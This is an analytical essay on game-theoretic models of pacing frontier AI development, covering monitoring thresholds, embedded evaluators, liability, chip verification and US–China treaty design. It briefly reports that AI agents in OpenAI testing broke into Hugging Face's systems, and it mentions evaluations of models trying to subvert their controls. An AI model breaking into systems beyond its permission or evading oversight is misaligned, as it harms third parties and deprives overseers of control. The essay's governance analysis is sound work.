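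Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build up a lead and keep it after its rival finds out. In the same example, the longest hidden period that pacing can survive is about six years if the disaster risk is 9 percent, but less than eleven months if it is 6 percent. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

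*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that when the winner gains a large advantage, rivals may deploy their systems as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting less attractive. A firm that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or not. Whether a firm waits therefore depends largely on whether it believes its restraint will change what its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh show that purely selfish firms could correctly believe this, but they do not show that existing companies do.

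### How much monitoring a shared limit would need

Suppose two developers agree to limit how fast they advance. Each earns 6 a quarter if both comply and 3 if both race. A developer that secretly breaks the limit earns 12 that quarter. Each quarter there is a chance h that somebody wins the contest and ends it, and neither developer counts anything that happens afterwards. If either detects a breach by the other, both race from then on.

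The discount factor is 1 − h, since the developers discount the future only because the contest may end. The detection condition given earlier becomes 6h ≤ 3(1 − h)q, where q is the chance of detecting a breach, or

q ≥ 2h/(1 − h).

The last column of the table shows what changes if the developers can check on each other and respond every month. In that column, each payoff is a third as large, and the quarterly chance of the contest ending is the same.

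| Chance that the contest ends in a quarter | Detection needed with quarterly checks | Detection needed with monthly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 40% | No monitoring is enough | 0.37 |

Quarterly checks fail, even with perfect detection, once the chance of the contest ending is above one third. Monthly checks can still work when that chance is 40 percent, and each one needs to catch only 37 percent of breaches. When the contest may end soon, a quick response to a breach is more useful than a thorough investigation that takes months.

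### Restraint that does not depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

The old promise depended only on Anthropic's own safeguards. If its rivals kept racing, Anthropic would have lost ground by keeping the promise, and nobody could stop it from changing its mind. This fits Binmore's view that announcing a commitment does not create one. The new policy considers how far behind rivals are, but not whether they show restraint too. It resembles the first part of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the leader may wait for the follower to catch up. In their model both firms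 then slow down together, but a real leader that waits has no assurance that this will happen.

Companies also pause for reasons unrelated to their rivals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. A company that has lost control of its own systems has good reason to stop and fix them whatever its competitors do. Such a pause is useful, but it is weak evidence that the company would hold back when it stood to gain by going on. It also ends when the company decides it has solved the problem, whereas restraint that depends on rivals would end when one of them broke the agreement, so the rivals would have to be able to see what the company was doing.

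### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The statement does not bind the signatories' employers, but it may make later steps easier by showing people in rival companies that many of their counterparts share their concern. Skilled employees could also withhold their labour, but asking the government to act does not commit them to doing so.

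On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The leaders of several rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, soon voiced support. Like Adam's promise to play dove, these statements prove little, since every developer gains when the others slow down.

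Anthropic was speeding up at the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI's help with the research. Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone, so it broke no agreement, and Amodei may have been sincere. But neither his call nor his rivals' support for it set a limit that anyone could keep or break. If faster research also brings the end of the contest closer, waiting makes an agreement harder to sustain. In the example above, if the chance that the contest ends in a given quarter rises from 10 to 30 percent, quarterly checks must be almost four times as likely to detect a violation.

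### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay included one specific step that Anthropic would take without waiting for anyone else, which was to bring in independent evaluators with roughly an employee's access. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began to carry this out in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had started to give METR this access and that METR would publish its results. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need the company's approval to publish.

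OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's staff will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
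| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Models, data and records relevant to the agreed questions, and discussions with employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain the effect |
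| Information from employees | METR had urged developers to allow private interviews | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced the company to invite them, but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.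 The known consequence for OpenAI of delivering less than Altman promised has been criticism.

These evaluators could help sustain a shared limit only if they measured what the limit covered. Of OpenAI's other three assessors, Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and test its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. This is valuable safety work, but none of the four is tasked with measuring how fast OpenAI is advancing, so a rival would learn little from them about whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed pace.

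METR's November work at Anthropic did measure speed, in a project that began well before the evaluators' programme. It also showed how hard it is to share such findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

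His reason is serious, and it applies to any inspection between rivals. The evidence that best shows how fast a company is moving may also help its competitors move faster. One solution is for an evaluator to see everything but tell the rivals only whether the company has stayed within the limit. This finding would work like the public label in Ramey and Watson's model. METR now does work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle apply the same test to both. The companies would first have to agree on a limit, and each would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence.

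The evaluators' independence would then matter even more. CNA reports that experts are concerned because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its work, though they give it access and computing credits. Others have closer commercial ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. In the arrangements that Ostrom studied, the monitors were users or answered to them. The equivalent here would be an evaluator that a company's rivals had helped choose and that the company could not dismiss on its own.

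Outside evaluators have shown that they will disagree with a company in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Supporters of voluntary coordination can fairly say that the public would not have learned this if Anthropic had refused METR access. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A public disagreement does not oblige the company to do anything, and no rival has said how it would respond to one.

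### The White House accord and the Illinois audit law

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to maintain internal controls and to let outside auditors or evaluators examine them. The government cannot enforce the accord in court, though it may find informal ways to punish a company that ignores it. The accord does not cover developers that did not sign, including those in other countries.

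Both Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their evaluators to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that its assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments may well satisfy the accord, and notes that OpenAI cited it without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. A promise that many companies can accept is likely to be modest, as with treaties that nearly every country joins. The accord may also have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge.

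Illinois has made auditing a legal duty. A company cannot escape a legal duty by revising its own policy, and it has less reason to fear moving first when its rivals have the same duty. But an audit can detect only departures from the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is the company's own safety plan, the auditor will not discover that the company has broken a limit shared with others, unless the plan includes that limit. The law's effect also depends on who chooses and pays the auditors and on whether officials act on the findings. A single state will have trouble enforcing its law against developers that do no business there.

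### Changing what a breach is worth

Besides improving monitoring, a designer can sustain restraint by making winning less valuable compared with losing. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise in advance to share very large profits from AI with society.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing the prize with the loser can reduce the chance of disaster. Sharing it with the public may be fair, but does not by itself have this effect. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and μ and the enmity e both equal 1, so that the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the winner gives a fifth of the prize to the loser, the loser gets a quarter as much as the winner keeps, which reduces the enmity to 0.75 and the chance of disaster to 33 percent. If the winner gives the loser a third, the enmity falls to 0.5 and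 both teams choose complete safety. But if the winner gives that third to the public, the loser still gets nothing, and the chance of disaster stays at 50 percent unless the teams also value what the public receives.

Sharing also makes a secret breach easier to deter. Suppose the winner in the quarterly example gets a prize of 240, the contest has a 10 percent chance of ending each quarter, and a breach raises a developer's chance of winning from one half to three quarters if the contest ends that quarter. The breach then brings the developer an extra 6 on average, and the chance of detection needed to deter it with quarterly checks rises from 0.22 to 0.44. If the winner must give a third of the prize to the loser, the chance needed falls to 0.30.

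The winner would have little reason to pay once it had a decisive lead, so the parties need to arrange the sharing beforehand, for example by holding stock in each other's companies. Even that works only if courts can still enforce shareholders' rights against a company that has become extremely powerful.

Liability works by reducing the gain from a breach. When the contest had a 40 percent chance of ending each quarter, even perfect quarterly monitoring failed to secure compliance. With an immediate fine of 7.5 for each detected breach, the developers would comply even if the checks detected only half of all breaches. That fine is slightly more than the 6 each developer earns in a quarter of mutual restraint.

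California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit may make developers more careful about incidents they can survive. Liability does less to deter the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Compulsory insurance or a deposit would help, since the company would pay before anything went wrong.

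### Competition law, newcomers and unequal positions

An agreement between competitors to slow development looks much like a cartel's agreement to hold back output. American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive does not automatically excuse one. To make a shared limit work, rivals would set it together, watch each other's progress and penalise a company that went faster, and these same steps would worry a competition authority. Holding shares in each other could raise similar concerns.

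Companies take less legal risk if each submits to evaluation separately. They could also ask the government to set the limit or to exempt a narrow safety agreement. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The warning deserves attention even from people who fear a catastrophe, because a developer can profit from a slowdown even if it makes no one safer. A limit that applies only above a certain level of danger, as determined by an independent judge, would be harder to abuse than a general agreement to go slowly.

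Newcomers can undermine an agreement even if every member keeps it. Suppose the two developers in the quarterly example together have a 10 percent chance of ending the contest, and outsiders have a separate 25 percent chance of winning it first. The members' discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.675, and the probability of detection needed with quarterly checks rises from 0.22 to 0.96. Members might discourage outsiders by denying them computer chips or customers, but that would make the competition problem worse.

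The leading company and its rivals are also likely to disagree about what is fair. Imagine a leader at 100 on some measure of capability and a follower at 80. If each may advance by 10 points, the leader keeps its advantage of 20. If each may advance by 10 percent, the gap grows to 22. If neither may go above 100, the leader has to stop while the follower catches up. The leader can defend the first two rules as equal treatment, and the follower can defend the third as a common standard. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader sometimes waits, but only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it prefers to keep its lead, even at the risk of disaster. As with other rules of division, the companies would find it easier to agree early, on a capability limit that none of them is close to reaching.

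## Agreements between states to limit frontier AI

Governments can remove some of the obstacles that stop companies from agreeing to slow down. A government can set one limit for all its developers, exempt them from competition law and control who buys advanced chips. But the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have no authority above them, so any pause they agreed to would have to be self-enforcing.

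### Which game the rivals are playing

Critics of a pause usually describe the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every task, as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

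*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether countries race depends on how bad their governments think a loss of control would be. In its model, each of two countries either races or pauses. A country that wins after pausing does so safely, but one that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs each country C.

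Suppose that the two are equally capable and that losing safely is worth nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. With the model's basic settings, a country that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82 percent, so it expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, however, a country that pauses has only an 18 percent chance of winning and still faces most of the danger, so pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

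Below 1.6, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a Stag Hunt, where each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each will pause regardless of what the other does. The table shows the results of the model's formulas under two changes to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Lowest C at which a country pauses if its rival pauses | Lowest C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
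|---|---|---|
| Basic settings | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner is harder to predict (twice the uncertainty) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Governments are therefore more likely to pause if they fear catastrophe more, think second place is tolerable, or doubt that they would win by racing. The country that is behind is harder to persuade. If the leader would win 80 percent of the time when both pause, it will pause at almost any value of C. The country behind will race unless C is above 3.1, because racing raises its chance of winning from 20 to 53 percent.

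Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of the danger are rising. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show that any government would rate a catastrophe at more than 1.6 times the value of winning. The model's "pause" is also closer to careful development than to stopping, since one country still goes on to build superintelligence safely and gains the advantage. Each country chooses only once, so the model leaves out secret breaches and the response to them.

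### How long a pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) accepts that the rivals start in a Prisoner's Dilemma and asks whether inspections could still make a pause worth keeping. During the pause, a leader and a follower stop improving their systems but continue safety research, and either can secretly resume development. The table shows what each choice is worth to a country before it pays for inspections.

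| The country's choice | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These figures come from a simple model in which survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other does not answer. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. Without inspections, advancing is better whatever the rival does.

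Now suppose that inspectors looking at a country that is secretly advancing would report it at an average rate of m findings a month. A finding is useful only if it arrives within the response window of w months. The chance that none arrives in time is e^(−mw). If one does arrive, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. This threat is credible, because a country that kept waiting would get only 0.6. A secret advance is therefore worth, on average,

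1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0)e^(−mw).

Complying is worth 2.5. Each country pays for inspections in advance, so their cost is the same whether it complies or cheats. Complying is at least as good if 2.2e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5, which requires

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

In Gan's example, inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m. The agreement is then worth 2.5 − 27m to each, compared with 1.0 from racing, so neither will accept it if m is above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Deterring a breakout requires m to be at least 0.383/w, where w is the time a country has to respond. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If countries have less time than that, the inspections needed to deter a breakout would leave each of them worse off than racing.

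Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This implies that about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, which help less as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme therefore moves faster the later it starts, so the response window shrinks even though neither country has visibly advanced.

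| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation can last until month 31.8 of a planned 36. From then on, the pause would end before a secret advance could succeed, so the calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start, because the countries need a window of 13.79 months and have only 12 on the first day.

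### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost to illustrate the argument, and acknowledges that there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control, so these dates are not forecasts. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds whenever computing power grows while capabilities stay frozen.

The result is very sensitive to how much the follower depends on the leader's ideas. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader, and progresses by its own research alone would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the basic monitoring cost. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. The length of the lead alone does not determine whether an agreement can start, because a six-month lead can mean a window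 of 12 months or of 4.4. Gan infers the follower's dependence from other assumptions, and nobody has measured it directly.

If two countries have equal capabilities, either would take the lead as soon as it broke out of an agreement. Whether they can cooperate, and for how long, depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation can never start. Even in the main example, Gan has to assume that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself, because a leader left alone until the scheduled end of the pause would restart and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts.

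The minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence also leaves a large risk, because a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. That level would deter a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but a government facing a reckless rival would want more protection. To reduce the chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to produce about 0.19 findings a month. That is six times the deterrent level and more than three times what either country would pay for.

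Inspections have turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, in which mutual compliance and racing are both equilibria. If one country advances, the other's best reply is still to advance, so each needs a reason to expect the other to comply.

Greater fear of catastrophe can weaken deterrence here, whereas in the model of Roussel and colleagues it always favours a pause. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the underlying scenario, a race that begins at once has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breakout would then rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking out until the pause has produced about six months of safety research. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both countries fear catastrophe equally. If only one of them is very afraid,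 the other may be able to exploit its reluctance to respond.

### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

The threat of restarting the race is one way to keep a laggard from advancing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain that gives the laggard less reason to race. The leader continues its research and the laggard stops. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, both race.

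The leader is then sure to be first to reach transformative AI, the breakthrough both want. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. Both also have fewer accidents, because only one country tests new systems and the other copies what has already worked.

In some cases, the leader will share and the laggard will refrain from racing only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it stops sharing. Both keep the bargain only at a gap of two. Stafford and Trager find this pattern when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that the laggard would never drop out on its own, and when much depends on who reaches transformative AI first.

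In the model, sharing knowledge with the laggard can sustain an agreement where paying it cash would fail, though for other parameter values only cash works. Under a cash agreement, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone and the leader has no reason to keep paying. Both can foresee this, so the agreement unravels like cooperation in a game with a known last round. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that the leader still has a reason to satisfy it.

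The agreement can hold even if the leading state cannot see the lagging state's research. If transformative AI is probably far off, or accidents are likely or very damaging, a lagging state that cheated would have to pay for research and risk an accident that exposed it, for only a small chance of overtaking the leader.

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In its first version, the two superpowers only wanted other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Many of those countries refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states without getting something in return, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could probably build them. The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. Some studies found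 that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of these studies also found that countries that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Alliances also protected many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb.

The bargain's main weakness as a model for AI is that the laggard must accept that its rival will reach the decisive technology first. It also lets the leader continue, so it removes one racer without pausing the frontier. And if the leader's ideas reach the follower more quickly during a pause, the response window gets shorter. Safety research avoids this problem. In Gan's example, an agreement that also requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6, which lets cooperation last until month 25.5.

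### How much of a head start a cheat would get

An agreement's design affects how far a cheat can get before the other side responds. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple test. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and h is the chance that the first country to defect wins if it does not, each country keeps the agreement when

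U(1 − p)h < 1.

If U is 1.5 and p is 10 percent, a country will defect only if its head start gives it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If U is 2, with the same p, a 56 percent chance is enough. Once p is above 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5, no head start makes defection worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie give this last condition as p above 1/U, which does not follow from their inequality. They admit that governments would probably rather lose to a rival than go extinct, which makes racing somewhat more tempting than the test implies.

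They propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or stop it from doing certain things. Under a verification agreement, the processors would only report. A country could break the limit at any moment, but its rival would soon know and could do the same, so h would stay close to one half. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would refuse to run forbidden work, and nobody could change the rules without the other parties' cryptographic signatures.

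The second design could give a successful cheat a larger lead, although it looks stronger because it binds the parties. A country that secretly found a way around the restrictions could use all its chips while its rival's were still locked, and could refuse to sign an update that would release them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification agreements would probably be more stable, unless a breach could be decisive within hours, before anyone could respond. They do not find this plausible at present. Under a verification agreement, however, a breach could start a sudden and very dangerous race, with all parties using their unrestricted chips.

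### Inspection that reassures can also expose

Rival states have limited their weapons before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty in 1991, and each reduced its deployed nuclear warheads to about the 6,000 the treaty allowed. American officials preparing for that treaty had distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. The last of these tasks corresponds to the response window in Gan's model.

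Such agreements are nevertheless uncommon. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers an explanation. In Gan's summary, the transparency that would assure a rival of a country's compliance can also threaten that country's security. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre also learn where it is and how its owner protects it. A rival could use this information to steal the models, sabotage the building or bomb it. If any inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival would also expose too much, two countries that would both prefer an agreement still cannot make one.

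Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources and omits the danger that accepting inspectors makes a country more vulnerable. Suppose this vulnerability lowers each country's payoff by 0.5 whether or not it complies. The most monitoring each would accept then falls from 0.0556 to 0.037 findings a month, and the critical window rises from 6.89 to 10.3 months. Cooperation would end just before month 6 instead of at month 18.9. Inspection methods that reveal less could therefore lengthen a pause as much as methods that use fewer resources.

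### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one country could check another's claims about its AI. It starts with chips, because frontier AI requires thousands of them and few companies can make them. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. With future chips, inspectors might verify location by timing how quickly each chip responds to signals from servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the responses.

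Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they are being used for. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. If the register accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little would remain for a large forbidden training run. An agreement could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. A slow connection can carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. However, developers are getting better at spreading training across many sites, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too.

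Most of these methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, so an early agreement would need the most intrusive inspections. If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments have the most reason to refuse those inspections. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers need no new hardware and can reveal many kinds of breach, but only if people are willing to talk.

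Secure chips could reduce what inspectors have to see, but then each side has to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, with the device locking itself if the two disagree. They also suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of new devices. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors examined one in every thousand, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one tampered device. A government that needed to tamper with only a few devices would probably escape this check.

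### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council that other countries could join.

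The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

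Limits on training would not be enough by themselves, because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. The draft therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This restriction is probably the draft's least enforceable part, because a few researchers can develop an idea without much equipment. Inspectors can count chips, but to detect banned research the coalition would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

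Tracking the chips might also help with the shrinking response window. In Gan's model, computing power speeds up a secret programme, and cooperation would end at month 10.9 if that power doubled every three months instead of six. A treaty that both recorded and slowed the growth of the two countries' chip stocks would give each country longer to respond.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before anyone else did. They expect the two powers to bring in most other countries by offering security and access to permitted AI, and to press the rest with export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project directly. These incentives and threats address the free riding that limits membership in Barrett's treaty model, provided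 that members are willing to carry out the threats even when doing so harms them. The draft is weakest politically. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information, and that governments did not yet have the will to adopt it.

### How a pause should end

Governments are more likely to enter a pause if they know how to get out of it. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set out criteria for ending the agreement entirely. The treaties mainly deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

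A fixed end date is the easiest rule to check, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the final months preparing to expand. A condition based on safety fits the purpose better. A council of experts could, for example, decide when AI development had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with the council, and companies with money at stake would try to influence it. Finke recommends combining the two approaches in a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it.

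Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months. If a country outside the treaty suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the members would still have time to stay ahead of it. A longer notice period would give the remaining members more warning but make it harder for any member to respond to an outsider. Leaving openly is less dangerous than a secret breakout because the other members can restart at the same time.

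A short fixed term can protect a paused leader even from an undetected advance by the follower, an advantage that Finke's discussion leaves out. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to overtake a paused leader, so an 11-month pause would end before a secret advance could succeed. By month 12 the catch-up time is down to 8.6 months, so a second term would have to be shorter. Short terms would not protect the follower from a breakout by the leader, and either government could refuse each renewal.

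### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

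Talks and an incident channel do not limit what either country develops. If the countries are in a Stag Hunt, talks could still help each judge whether the other would keep a limit. The incident channel could also become useful under a later agreement. Gan's model assumes that every finding of a breach is true, but real inspectors would sometimes mistake an accident or a permitted project for a breakout. A working channel could let the accused government explain itself before its rival restarted development. The explanation would have to come quickly, because in Gan's example a one-month delay in responding makes cooperation end at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9.
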